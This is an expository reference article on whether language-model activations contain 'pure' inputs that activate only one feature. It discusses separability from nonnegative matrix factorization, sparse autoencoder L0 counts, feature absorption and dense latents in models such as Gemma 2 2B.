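# Do neural network activations contain inputs that activate only one feature?

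## Features, mixtures and the meaning of a pure example

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one at each layer. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, often treat each list as a sum of simpler parts that each represent a property of the input, such as that the text is in French or that the current word names a weekday. They can observe only the sums, so they have to infer the parts.

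The same problem comes up in chemistry, satellite imaging and text analysis. It becomes easy if every part appears alone in at least one example, because the parts are then already in the data and an algorithm only has to pick them out. There are methods that are proven to work in that case. Whether they apply to neural networks depends on whether there are *pure examples*, inputs that activate exactly one feature.

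### Activations as sums of features

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, the positions are tokens (words and fragments of words), so a paragraph of a hundred tokens produces a hundred activation vectors at each layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, where each activation vector has 512 entries.

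They describe such a vector with an additive model:

x = b + Σ h_i v_i + noise, with h_i ≥ 0

Here x is the activation vector and b is an offset that is the same for every input. A *feature* is a property that researchers assume the network represents. Feature i has a direction v_i and a strength h_i on a given input, which is zero when the feature is absent. For example, a layer with two neurons might have b = (1, 1) and two features with directions v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8). If the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 5, the activation is (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 5). Someone who sees only (6, 5) can't tell how many features contributed to it.

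When N activation vectors, with b subtracted, form the columns of a matrix X, the model becomes X ≈ VH, apart from noise. The columns of V are the n feature directions. H holds the strengths, with one row per feature and one column per input. Only H has to be nonnegative. Much of the older theory also requires nonnegative directions, which would be a problem because activations in many layers take negative values. But Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, drop that requirement and remark that most uniqueness proofs for their kind of factorization don't use it.

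The additive model is a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If there are no true features, whether an example is pure depends on the description used.

The model allows n to exceed d, the number of dimensions of the layer. When a network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, the feature directions cannot all be linearly independent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero gives 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the first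 two features are active at strength 1 each, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right pair but halves their strengths (this calculation is not from the paper). If all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, so no method can distinguish it from the activation of an input with no features.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is commonly used to estimate V and H when n exceeds d. It is a small model with a dictionary of learned directions, each called a *latent*. Given an activation, the SAE subtracts a bias, computes one score per latent, sets negative scores to zero, and rebuilds the activation as the sum of the directions weighted by their scores. Training lowers the rebuilding error and penalises the total of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with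 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the same 512 neurons.

The *L0* of an input is the number of latents with a nonzero score on it. If an SAE with six latents returns (0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0.3, 0), L0 is 2. Papers often give only the average L0, which can hide inputs with a single active latent. For example, three inputs with L0 of 1, 2 and 6 have an average of 3. A latent is also only an estimate of a feature, so an input with an L0 of 1 is pure by the SAE's count but may still activate more than one feature.

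### Separability

The condition that makes recovery easy is called *separability*, and it comes from image analysis. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden studied when nonnegative matrix factorization finds the true parts of a picture. This method writes a table of nonnegative numbers as the product of two nonnegative tables. Their test images show a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, which gives 16 parts and 256 images covering every combination. Separability requires each part to have a pixel that lights up when, and only when, that part is present. Separability and the full set of combinations together guarantee that the factorization returns the correct parts.

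Nonnegative matrix factorization is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect any algorithm to stay fast on every instance as the number of parts grows. In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) gave an algorithm and proved that it runs in polynomial time if the data are separable, with no other assumption. In their motivating example, the data are documents, the parts are topics, and each topic has a word that occurs in no other topic.

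Both papers place the separability condition on the coordinates of the data, which are pixels in one and words in the other. For activations, the relevant version swaps rows and columns, so the condition applies to the data points instead. For every feature i, H must have a column whose only nonzero entry is in row i. Every feature then has at least one pure input.

The small matrix below shows why it helps. Its first four inputs come from Gillis (2014), *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, and the fifth is added here. Rows of X are neurons, and the offset b is zero.

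```
        X                   V                H

0   1   1   1   1       0   1   1     1   0   0   0.5   2
1   0   1   1   2   =   1   0   1  ·  0   1   0   0.5   1
1   1   0   1   3       1   1   0     0   0   1   0.5   0
```

Inputs 1, 2 and 3 have one active feature each, so they are copies of the columns of V. (An input with strength 3 would be three times as long but point the same way.) Inputs 4 and 5 are mixtures, which somebody who has only X can discover. Input 4 is half the sum of the first three, and input 5 is twice input 1 plus input 2. Input 1 is not a mixture of the others, because its first entry is 0 and theirs are all positive. Any sum of the others with nonnegative weights, not all zero, would have a positive first entry. The same argument covers input 2 through its second entry and input 3 through its third. So the three inputs that are not mixtures of other inputs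 give V, up to order and length (which is a matter of convention), and solving for the weights then gives H. Arora and colleagues describe the hidden factor as "hiding in plain sight". Geometrically, the pure inputs are at the corners of the data cloud.

Separability requires one pure input per feature and places no restriction on the other inputs. This is a weaker condition than the one in early topic-model methods with guarantees, which assumed that *every* document has a single topic. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, count that assumption among the serious limitations of earlier work. With 131,072 features and 8 billion activations, the largest dictionary and the data set of Bricken and colleagues, separability could hold with about one pure activation in 61,000 (arithmetic done for this reference). A high average number of active features therefore does not refute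 separability on its own. The difficulty is that every feature needs a pure input, however rare the feature is.

### Pure inputs, anchors and selective latents

People easily mix up three conditions here. They differ in which matrix they concern, and in whether they concern its rows or its columns.

| Condition | Where to look | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pure input | a column of H | exactly one nonzero entry |
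| Anchor | a row of V | exactly one nonzero entry |
| Selective latent | a row of H | nonzero on one kind of input only |

An *anchor* is a coordinate of the data that only one feature uses. In a topic model it is a word, and Arora, Ge and Moitra give "soccer" as a possible anchor for the topic of sports. In a network it would be a neuron with a single meaning. Pan and Gillis (2019), in *Generalized Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe both conditions for text: a pure document discusses only one topic, and an anchor word belongs to only one topic. A pixel can be either a data point or a coordinate. In hyperspectral imaging, each pixel is a data point that records light at a hundred or more wavelengths, so a "pure pixel" (nothing but grass, or nothing but road) is a pure input. The private pixels of Donoho and Stodden are coordinates, so they are anchors.

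Neither condition implies the other. Every stick figure in the 2003 test set has four limbs, so no image is pure, although all 16 parts have anchors. In the matrix above, three inputs are pure but no neuron is an anchor, because each neuron responds to two features.

Each anchored feature needs a neuron to itself, so a layer of 512 neurons can provide anchors for at most 512 features. In superposition, a layer has more features than neurons, so some features must lack anchors. Donoho and Stodden similarly note that their rule for images forces the parts to be linearly independent. Pure inputs have no such limit. For example, when three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each can occur alone, and those are the inputs on which simple decoding succeeds. Shi and colleagues also treat two features that share a single dimension, one pointing up and one down, each active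 independently with probability p. At p = 0.01, just under 2% of inputs contain one feature alone and 0.01% contain both (again an added calculation). With a hundred thousand features instead of two, any one of them would be more likely to occur with others.

A neuron with several meanings is therefore evidence against an anchor, but it provides little evidence about pure inputs. Such neurons are common. One in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

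Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Every input in this example is pure, but the neuron's output is the same for both features on which it fires, so pure inputs help tell features apart only when those features have different directions.

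The distinction also affects how reassuring earlier work is. Arora and colleagues (2011) report that people regard approximate separability as "a fairly benign assumption", but *Scalable methods for nonnegative matrix factorizations of near-separable tall-and-skinny matrices* (2014) calls separability "a severe and restrictive assumption". The more favorable view rests largely on anchor words. A typical topic model has 50 to 100 topics and a vocabulary of thousands or tens of thousands, far more words than it needs as anchors, and Gillis notes that practitioners find anchor words more plausible than pure documents. A layer in superposition, however, has more features than coordinates, so the good record of anchor words is no reason to expect pure activations.

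*Selective latents* are the likeliest source of error in work on language models, because researchers describe latents by the inputs that activate them. Consider an invented H with three latents and four tokens:

```
            Tuesday   Tuesday   if   the
latent 1       5         4       0    0
latent 2       2         2       2    2
latent 3       0         0       3    0
```

Latent 1 is highly selective, since it responds only to "Tuesday", but another latent is always active with it. Latent 2 is active on every input and still has a pure input, the token "the", on which no other latent is active. A finding that some latent fires only on weekday names therefore describes a row of H and doesn't show whether any column has only one active latent. The word "purity" can be confusing here because it has also been used for a property of rows. Bricken and colleagues want a clear description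 of the data points that activate each feature, and they relate this to a criterion that earlier authors called "purity".

### Grades of purity

An activation is pure in the strict sense if only one feature has nonzero strength, b is zero, and there is no noise. Real activations will hardly ever meet this standard, so a useful claim about purity needs an explicit, weaker one.

The mildest relaxation is to subtract a fixed background first. Every stick figure image contains the same 12-pixel torso, which breaks the rules Donoho and Stodden had set. When they ran the factorization without subtracting the torso, it found the limbs but left traces of the torso on several of them. In the additive model, the torso belongs in b. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues subtract a learned bias for much the same purpose. Subtraction works only for something constant, so a feature that is active on most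 inputs with *varying* strength stays in H.

An input is *near-pure* when one feature supplies almost all of the activation. Arora and colleagues allow for this in the 2011 paper, requiring that, after scaling, the main entry be at least 1 − ε and the others add up to less than ε. They wrote the condition for words, but it carries over to inputs. With ε = 0.05, an input with scaled strengths (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) passes. The first "Tuesday" above, with strengths 5 and 2, does not, because its main latent supplies only 5/7, or 71%. Counted by squared strength, the share is 25/29, or 86%, assuming perpendicular directions of length 1, so both the share and the measure need to be stated. Barbarino and colleagues instead grade how far the whole cloud of inputs reaches towards the corners, with separability as the strongest case.

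The weakest grade is purity relative to a chosen dictionary. In Gillis's example, changing the dictionary changes which inputs are pure. His matrix has a second exact factorization, in which V is the identity matrix and H is X itself, so each neuron is a feature. Input 1, which was pure, now contains features 2 and 3 in equal amounts, and all five inputs have at least two active features. All three neurons have become anchors. The activations are the same in both factorizations, so whether input 1 is pure depends on the choice of V and cannot be determined from its activations alone.

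Any input can count as pure if the dictionary is large enough. Pan and Gillis observe that every nonnegative matrix is separable if each column counts as its own component, which is why they look for the smallest number of components. Enlarging an SAE's dictionary can have a similar but weaker effect. For example, if a dictionary has one latent for French text and one for weekdays, and a larger dictionary adds one for French weekdays, the token "mardi" could activate two latents in the smaller dictionary and only one in the larger. A claim that an input has an L0 of 1 is therefore incomplete without the size of the dictionary.

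Under superposition, even knowing the dictionary of feature directions may not be enough to tell whether an activation is pure. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). It could be five units of the third feature alone, or three of the first plus four of the second. Arora and colleagues prove that when the directions are linearly dependent, some data point can be written as a mixture of either of two sets of components that have no member in common. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) also notes that a known dictionary may not determine the feature strengths unless its directions are linearly independent. The usual remedy is to choose the explanation with the fewest features, which makes (3, 4) a pure example of the third feature. But this classification depends partly on the rule. If the network actually combined the first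 two features, the sparsest explanation is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the activation alone.

### Features that fill a circle

So far each feature has had a single direction. But in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the days of the week lie in order on a circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and so do the months. They therefore let a feature assign each input in some set a point f_i in a low-dimensional space. The feature is active on that set, and the activation is a sum of terms V_i f_i, where V_i is a matrix that places the point in the feature's own line or plane.

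Not every plane qualifies as one feature. If some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent pieces, or into pieces that never occur together, it is reducible. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and dog breeds with one axis each in the second. (Engels and colleagues call the independent case "separable", which has nothing to do with separability in the sense of Donoho and Stodden.)

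On this definition, a point is most naturally called "pure" when only one term V_i f_i is nonzero, wherever on the circle the point lies. If we count single directions instead, whether a point is pure depends on the dictionary. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at about 51. If the dictionary contains the two axes of the plane (and their opposites, since strengths cannot be negative), Tuesday is a mixture, with 0.62 of one axis and 0.78 of the other. If it contains one latent per day, Tuesday is pure. Engels and colleagues expect SAEs to move towards the second kind of dictionary, because the sparsity penalty discourages having two latents active at once but adds little penalty for placing many latents around the circle. A single latent active on "Tuesday" would then mark a position on a feature, rather than being a feature itself.

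A search for pure columns runs into a form of the same difficulty. Pan and Gillis construct data along a curve on which no point is a mixture of the others, so every point counts as pure and there appear to be as many components as points. For circular features, it seems more sensible to ask whether the *plane* occurs alone. Engels and colleagues also report that the leading axis of their clusters is usually an "intensity" that appears as the radius of the circle, which suggests treating the radius as the feature's strength and the angle as its value. A near-pure share for the plane could then be calculated directly from the size of V_i f_i.

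Researchers' arguments about language models lead to three answers. One is that no input is pure, because many features are active on every token. Another is that some inputs are nearly pure, with one feature supplying almost all of the activation after the background is removed. The third is that pure inputs are unnecessary, because an algorithm can recover the features from mixtures if the mixtures vary enough.

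## The case that no feature occurs alone: counting active features

The view that no input activates only one feature is based on the many things that are true of even a single word. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, expect the activation at the token "Canada" to be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and others. "North America" occurs alone only if every other feature is absent at that position, and a network may have hundreds of thousands of features. Each is very likely to be absent, but it can still be very unlikely that they are all absent at once.

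### The chance of occurring alone

Let p_j be the share of inputs on which feature j is active, and suppose that features are active independently of each other. Theorists often make this assumption. For example, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, switch on each of n features independently with the same probability p. Feature i is the only active feature if it is active and all the others are not:

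P(only i) = p_i · Π (1 − p_j), where the product runs over all j other than i

When p_j is small, 1 − p_j is almost equal to e^(−p_j). At p_j = 0.01, for instance, the two numbers are 0.99 and 0.99005. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the p_j add up to L, the average number of active features per input. If p_i is small enough to leave out of that sum, the result is

P(only i) ≈ p_i · e^(−L)

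(This derivation and the calculations based on it are original to this reference.) The estimate is too high when some features are *dense*, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as active on more than 10% of tokens. For example, a feature that is active half of the time is absent with probability 0.5, but the estimate uses e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

The table below applies the formula to a feature that is active on one input in 100,000. The last column uses 8 billion activations, the number Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on. The feature is active on about 80,000 of them.

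| L | Chance that no other feature is active | How often the feature occurs alone | Expected pure inputs in 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | one input in 2 million | 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | one input in 2 billion | 4 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^−9 | one input in 49 trillion | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^−22 | one input in 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^−17 |

Collecting more data helps only for the small values of L at the top of the table. Each additional active feature multiplies the amount of data needed by e, or about 2.7, so going from L = 10 to L = 50 multiplies it by about 2 × 10^17. At L = 50, the feature never occurs alone in practice.

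### Rare features

Separability requires a pure input for every feature, so whether it holds depends on the rarest features. Summing the formula over all features gives the share of inputs that are pure for *some* feature, L · e^(−L), which is 15% at L = 3 and about one in 2,200 at L = 10. With an average of 10 active features, 8 billion activations would include 3.6 million pure inputs, but these would be spread very unevenly. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens would have about 3,600 of them, a feature at 10^−5 would have about four, and a feature at 10^−7 would most likely have none. A search of such data would therefore find many pure inputs even though separability would fail.

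If a feature has m pure inputs on average, the chance that it has none is about e^(−m). The largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 131,072 features, so m has to be about 15 for every feature to give a 95% chance that all of them have at least one pure input. If an average of L = 3 features are active per token, each feature must be active on at least one token in 27 million. At L = 10, each must be active on at least one token in 25,000. At L = 20, each would have to be active on about 90% of tokens, which is impossible because far more than 20 features would then be active on the average token.

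Many latents are rarer than one in 25,000. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the logarithm of a latent's frequency roughly follows a bell curve, so frequencies differ by orders of magnitude. The rarest are near 10^−7, partly because the training procedure treats a latent as dead, and tries to revive it, if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. The typical frequency also falls as the dictionary grows while the number of active latents, L, stays fixed. The mean must fall, because it equals L divided by the number of latents. Researchers build larger dictionaries to find rarer features, which are the least likely to have a pure input.

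The argument concerns all other features together, so it doesn't show that any particular pair often co-occurs. If features are independent, feature j is active on a fraction p_j of the inputs where feature i is active, regardless of L. So even with L = 50, nearly every pair of features can have a very low co-occurrence rate, and one recovery theorem requires this instead of pure inputs.

### What L0 can tell about L

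How often a feature occurs alone depends heavily on L, because L is an exponent in the formula. The available numbers are for L0, the number of active latents in an SAE. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The model card for one set, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists target L0 values of 10–20 ("small"), 30–60 ("medium") and 60–150 ("large") and recommends "medium" for most tasks. For the older Gemma 2 models, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a standard set of SAEs with an average L0 close to 100. If L were 30, the lowest "medium" value, a feature with frequency 10^−5 would occur alone on one input in 10^18.

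But whoever trains an SAE chooses its L0, directly or indirectly. In a TopK SAE, the trainer picks a number k, and the SAE keeps the k largest scores on every input and sets the others to zero. Every input then has the same L0, and a new latent can become active only if another one drops out, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out. Such an SAE can't provide evidence about pure inputs, because with k = 32 it returns 32 latents even for an input with one feature. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the average L0 is fixed but L0 varies from input to input, as *Priors in Time* (2025) describes. In other designs, the trainer penalizes active latents and adjusts the strength of the penalty until L0 is where they want it.

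The Gemma Scope 2 targets include both 10 and 150 latents per token for activations from the same model. Using 150 instead of 10 in the formula changes the estimated number of pure inputs by a factor of more than 10^60. L0 depends on the choice of target, so a published L0 can't be treated as a measurement of L.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 nevertheless has a correct value, and that most SAEs are below it. They built artificial data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, but in the one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features that tend to occur together. With L0 held at 5, the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88 and the mixed one had 2.73, so training to minimise this error favours the mixed dictionary.

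Nobody knows the true L0 for real models, so they use an indirect measure, the average similarity between the directions of different latents. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data the similarity was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few latents also peaked around that L0. They also found many public SAEs with an L0 under 100.

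If 200 is about right, pure inputs are even less likely than the published L0 values indicate, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are much too low than at finding the best one, since the curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range. They also suspect that a single L0 setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others. A different test gives lower numbers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that identify the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. The cleanest came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second half, although the researchers warn against treating any of these values as optimal.

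A low L0 also makes some inputs that contain several features look as if they contain only one. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, an SAE with an average of one active latent per input reconstructed the data better than the correct dictionary did under the same limit, even though its latents barely resembled the true features. Many inputs would activate only one latent in that SAE, but most of them would contain several features.

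### Features that imply other features

The argument so far assumes that features are independent, but features of language clearly are not. Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy as a pair of features in which the child is active only when the parent is active too. One of their examples is the word "short", which always starts with S. If "short" and "starts with S" are both features, "short" can never occur alone. The probability is exactly zero, so collecting more data won't turn up an example. The parent can occur alone only on inputs where none of its children is active. If every word that starts with S has a feature of its own, "starts with S" never occurs alone either.

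Features can also exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention that one token cannot represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at the same time. If all features excluded each other, no input would have more than one. But exclusion usually applies within a group of alternatives, and then it can make pure inputs impossible. In the stick figures of Donoho and Stodden, for example, each limb is always in one of its four positions, so L is 4 and no image is pure. If the 16 positions were independent, about 5% of images would show exactly one of them.

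The same may be true of tokens. A word belongs to some language, has some part of speech and starts with some character. If the network has a feature for every option in just two of these groups, every word activates at least two features, whatever the value of L. This argument depends on every option having a feature. A network trained mostly on English text could treat English as the default and represent only departures from it, so English words would have no active language feature. Whether networks do this is an empirical question that counting can't answer.

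SAEs tend to hide hierarchies through what Chanin and colleagues call *feature absorption*. They demonstrate it with four perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 0 is active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features are independent, an SAE with four latents recovers them perfectly. They then trained an SAE on data in which feature 1 occurs only together with feature 0. In this SAE, the latent for feature 1 had the combined direction v_0 + v_1, and the latent for feature 0 was active only when feature 1 was absent. The SAE can rebuild the input v_0 + v_1 with one latent instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse. About 4.5% of the inputs in this data set contain only features 0 and 1 (this report's calculation), and each of them has an L0 of 1 even though two features are active.

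The same thing happens in a real model. In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. Chanin and colleagues compared both latents with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to find the "starts with S" direction in the activations. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the other latent's. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When they set the "short" latent to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

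The experiment gives a reason to count two features for "short", because the model seems to use the same direction for "short" as for other words that start with S. The SAE could still be right that "short" is a single feature whose direction happens to overlap with those of other S-words. The activations alone can't settle this, because whether an input is pure depends on the dictionary. Either way, a low L0 on a token is weak evidence of purity unless one has checked that the active latent has not absorbed its parents.

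### Inputs with little activity

The best reply to the counting argument is that L is an average, and some inputs may have far fewer active features than others. If L is allowed to vary by input, the average of e^(−L) is always at least as large as e^(−average L). It can be far larger, because e^(−L) falls so steeply that a few inputs with a low L can outweigh all the rest.

Suppose that the expected number of active features is 1 on 1% of inputs and 50 on the other 99%. The overall average is 49.5, and the formula with that average gives a chance of 3 × 10^−22 that no other feature is active. But on the inputs where the expected number is 1, the chance is e^(−1), or 37%, so no other feature is active on about 0.37% of all inputs.

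That figure still has to be combined with the chance that the feature itself is present. Quiet inputs have about a fiftieth of the usual activity. If this applies equally to all features, one with an overall frequency of 10^−5 has a frequency of 2 × 10^−7 on quiet inputs. It then occurs alone on about one input in 1.3 billion, or six times in 8 billion, compared with an expected 1.5 × 10^−17 times without the quiet inputs. If the feature is instead just as common on quiet inputs as elsewhere, it occurs alone about 290 times. If it never occurs on quiet inputs, they don't raise the expected number.

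Some evidence suggests that the number of active features varies between inputs. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) plotted the number of active latents per input for an SAE in which that number could vary. It ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. They trained SAEs with averages of 16, 32 and 64 active latents on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but don't say which SAE the plot shows or what share of inputs had only one active latent.

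The plot has a peak at the low end, which consists of activations on the marker that opens a text. Bussmann and colleagues see this as an advantage of their method, since an activation with little information in it should need few latents. The peak is less encouraging for separability. When the marker is the first token, a model that processes text from left to right has no earlier tokens to use, so it computes the same activation every time. The peak may therefore be one data point repeated many times, and could supply a pure input for one feature at most. Inputs with few active features could makeseparability more plausible only if they included every feature at some point, even the rare ones, and features with parents would still be excluded.

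### Why large topic models are different

A result about topic models seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Most large topic models are approximately separable*, claim that topic models are usually separable when the data have many dimensions. Ding (2015), in *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure*, states this precisely and proves it. The model has W words and K topics, and each topic is a list of word frequencies that add up to 1. It is approximately separable if each topic has a word whose frequency in every other topic is at most λ times its frequency in the given topic, where λ is a small fraction.

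The proof assumes that each topic is drawn independently from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a common choice in topic modelling. Sampling a topic from this distribution is equivalent to drawing an independent gamma random number with parameter β0 for each word, then dividing each number by their total. When β0 is small, most of these numbers are tiny. At β0 = 0.01, a usual choice, about 80% of them are below 10^−10 before the division (this report's calculation). Most words are therefore practically absent from most topics.

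Each word has some probability q of being nearly exclusive to topic 1. After a correction for the division, words are independent, so the chance that none of the W words is nearly exclusive to topic 1 is at most e^(−Wq). The chance that at least one of the K topics has no such word is therefore at most Ke^(−Wq). With K fixed, this chance falls exponentially as the vocabulary grows. Ding also drew 1,000 random sets of topics for each of five realistic sizes, with 12,419 to 141,043 words and 50 or 100 topics. At β0 = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, at least 99.6% of the sets were approximately separable for each size.

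This result about anchor words depends on having far more words than topics. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama, 2015) uses a collection of *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 14,943 words and about 100 topics, or 150 words per topic, whereas the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 256 latents per neuron. The result also doesn't imply that pure documents exist. Ding and colleagues treat the existence of documents with predominantly one topic as an additional assumption that a rival method needs.

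One could try to apply the proof to inputs by letting inputs take the place of words and features the place of topics. Eight billion inputs are certainly many more than 131,072 features. But q shrinks quickly as K grows. Leaving out constants, Ding's condition for separability is that W / log W is at least

K · (K − 1 + 1/λ)^(β0 · K)

With 100 topics, β0 = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the exponent is 1 and the second factor is 199. With 131,072 features and the same β0 and λ, the exponent is 1,311 and the second factor has more than 6,700 digits (again an added calculation). The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so pure inputs may still exist, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them.

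Ding also treats a simpler case that shows the same growth. It uses K random rankings of 100 items, and each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of items corresponds to a word. A pair belongs to a ranking if its first item is ranked above its second, which has probability 1/2. With 10 rankings, a pair belongs to one particular ranking and no other with probability 1/1,024, so each ranking has about 10 exclusive pairs. In Ding's simulation, 92.9% of the sets of 10 rankings were separable. With 20 rankings, the expected number of exclusive pairs per ranking drops to 0.009 (this report's calculation), and separability is practically impossible.

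The exponent β0 · K has much the same role as L in the counting formula, since it determines how many topics use a typical word to a noticeable degree. With 131,072 features, lowering β0 to about 0.000008 would keep the exponent at 1. But that amounts to assuming that only a few features are active on each input, which is the point in dispute. The Dirichlet model also makes the features independent before the division, so it cannot represent a child feature that always appears with its parent.

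## Directions that are active on most inputs

The counting argument relies on many rare features, but a single feature active on every token would rule out pure examples of all the others, without assuming independence. Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson recall that their team often assumed these latents were uninterpretable noise. Noise would not affect purity, but any quantity the network carries at every token would be part of every activation.

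*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides the most detailed evidence. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues examined latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Most of their analysis uses the Gemma Scope SAEs (the predecessors of Gemma Scope 2) with about 16,000 latents per layer. These are *JumpReLU* SAEs, which set a latent's score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. For one experiment, the researchers also trained their own TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text.

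### Removing the dense subspace

That experiment tests whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25, the model's last layer, and took the directions of all its dense latents. These directions span a subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of them. They removed the part of each activation that lies in this subspace and trained a second SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

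With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the second SAE had almost no dense latents, while the third still had many. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 training steps, and longer training did not change it.

If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the second SAE should have had them too. So the dense latents come from a fairly small set of directions in the activations. But this doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature. Many rare features could share a component in one direction, making their sum along it nonzero on most tokens. Removing that direction would then also remove the dense latent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind, but they don't know how to tell which.

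The evidence is stronger for the dense subspace than for the individual latents in it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs with different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different dense latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar for latents that are mostly rare. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. Some latents almost never reappeared with another seed, but as a group they spanned much the same subspace each time. SAEs trained on artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace also recovered the subspace but not the features. A dense latent may therefore be one of many possible axes for a subspace that is really in the network.

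### What dense latents respond to

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six kinds, with an automatic test for each. For two kinds, they also changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its output.

| Kind | Test | Intervention on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | No |
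| Context binding | More than 75% of the changes after steering go in the expected direction | Yes |
| Output entropy | More than 0.2 of the latent's encoder weight lies in the 10 directions with the least effect on next-token scores | Yes |
| Initial letter | At least 90% of the 100 tokens whose scores the latent raises most, or lowers most, start with the same character | No |
| Word class | AUC above 0.75 for predicting the latent from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | No |
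| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | No |

(The encoder weight is the vector with which the SAE computes a latent's score. The AUC measures how good a prediction is, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect.)

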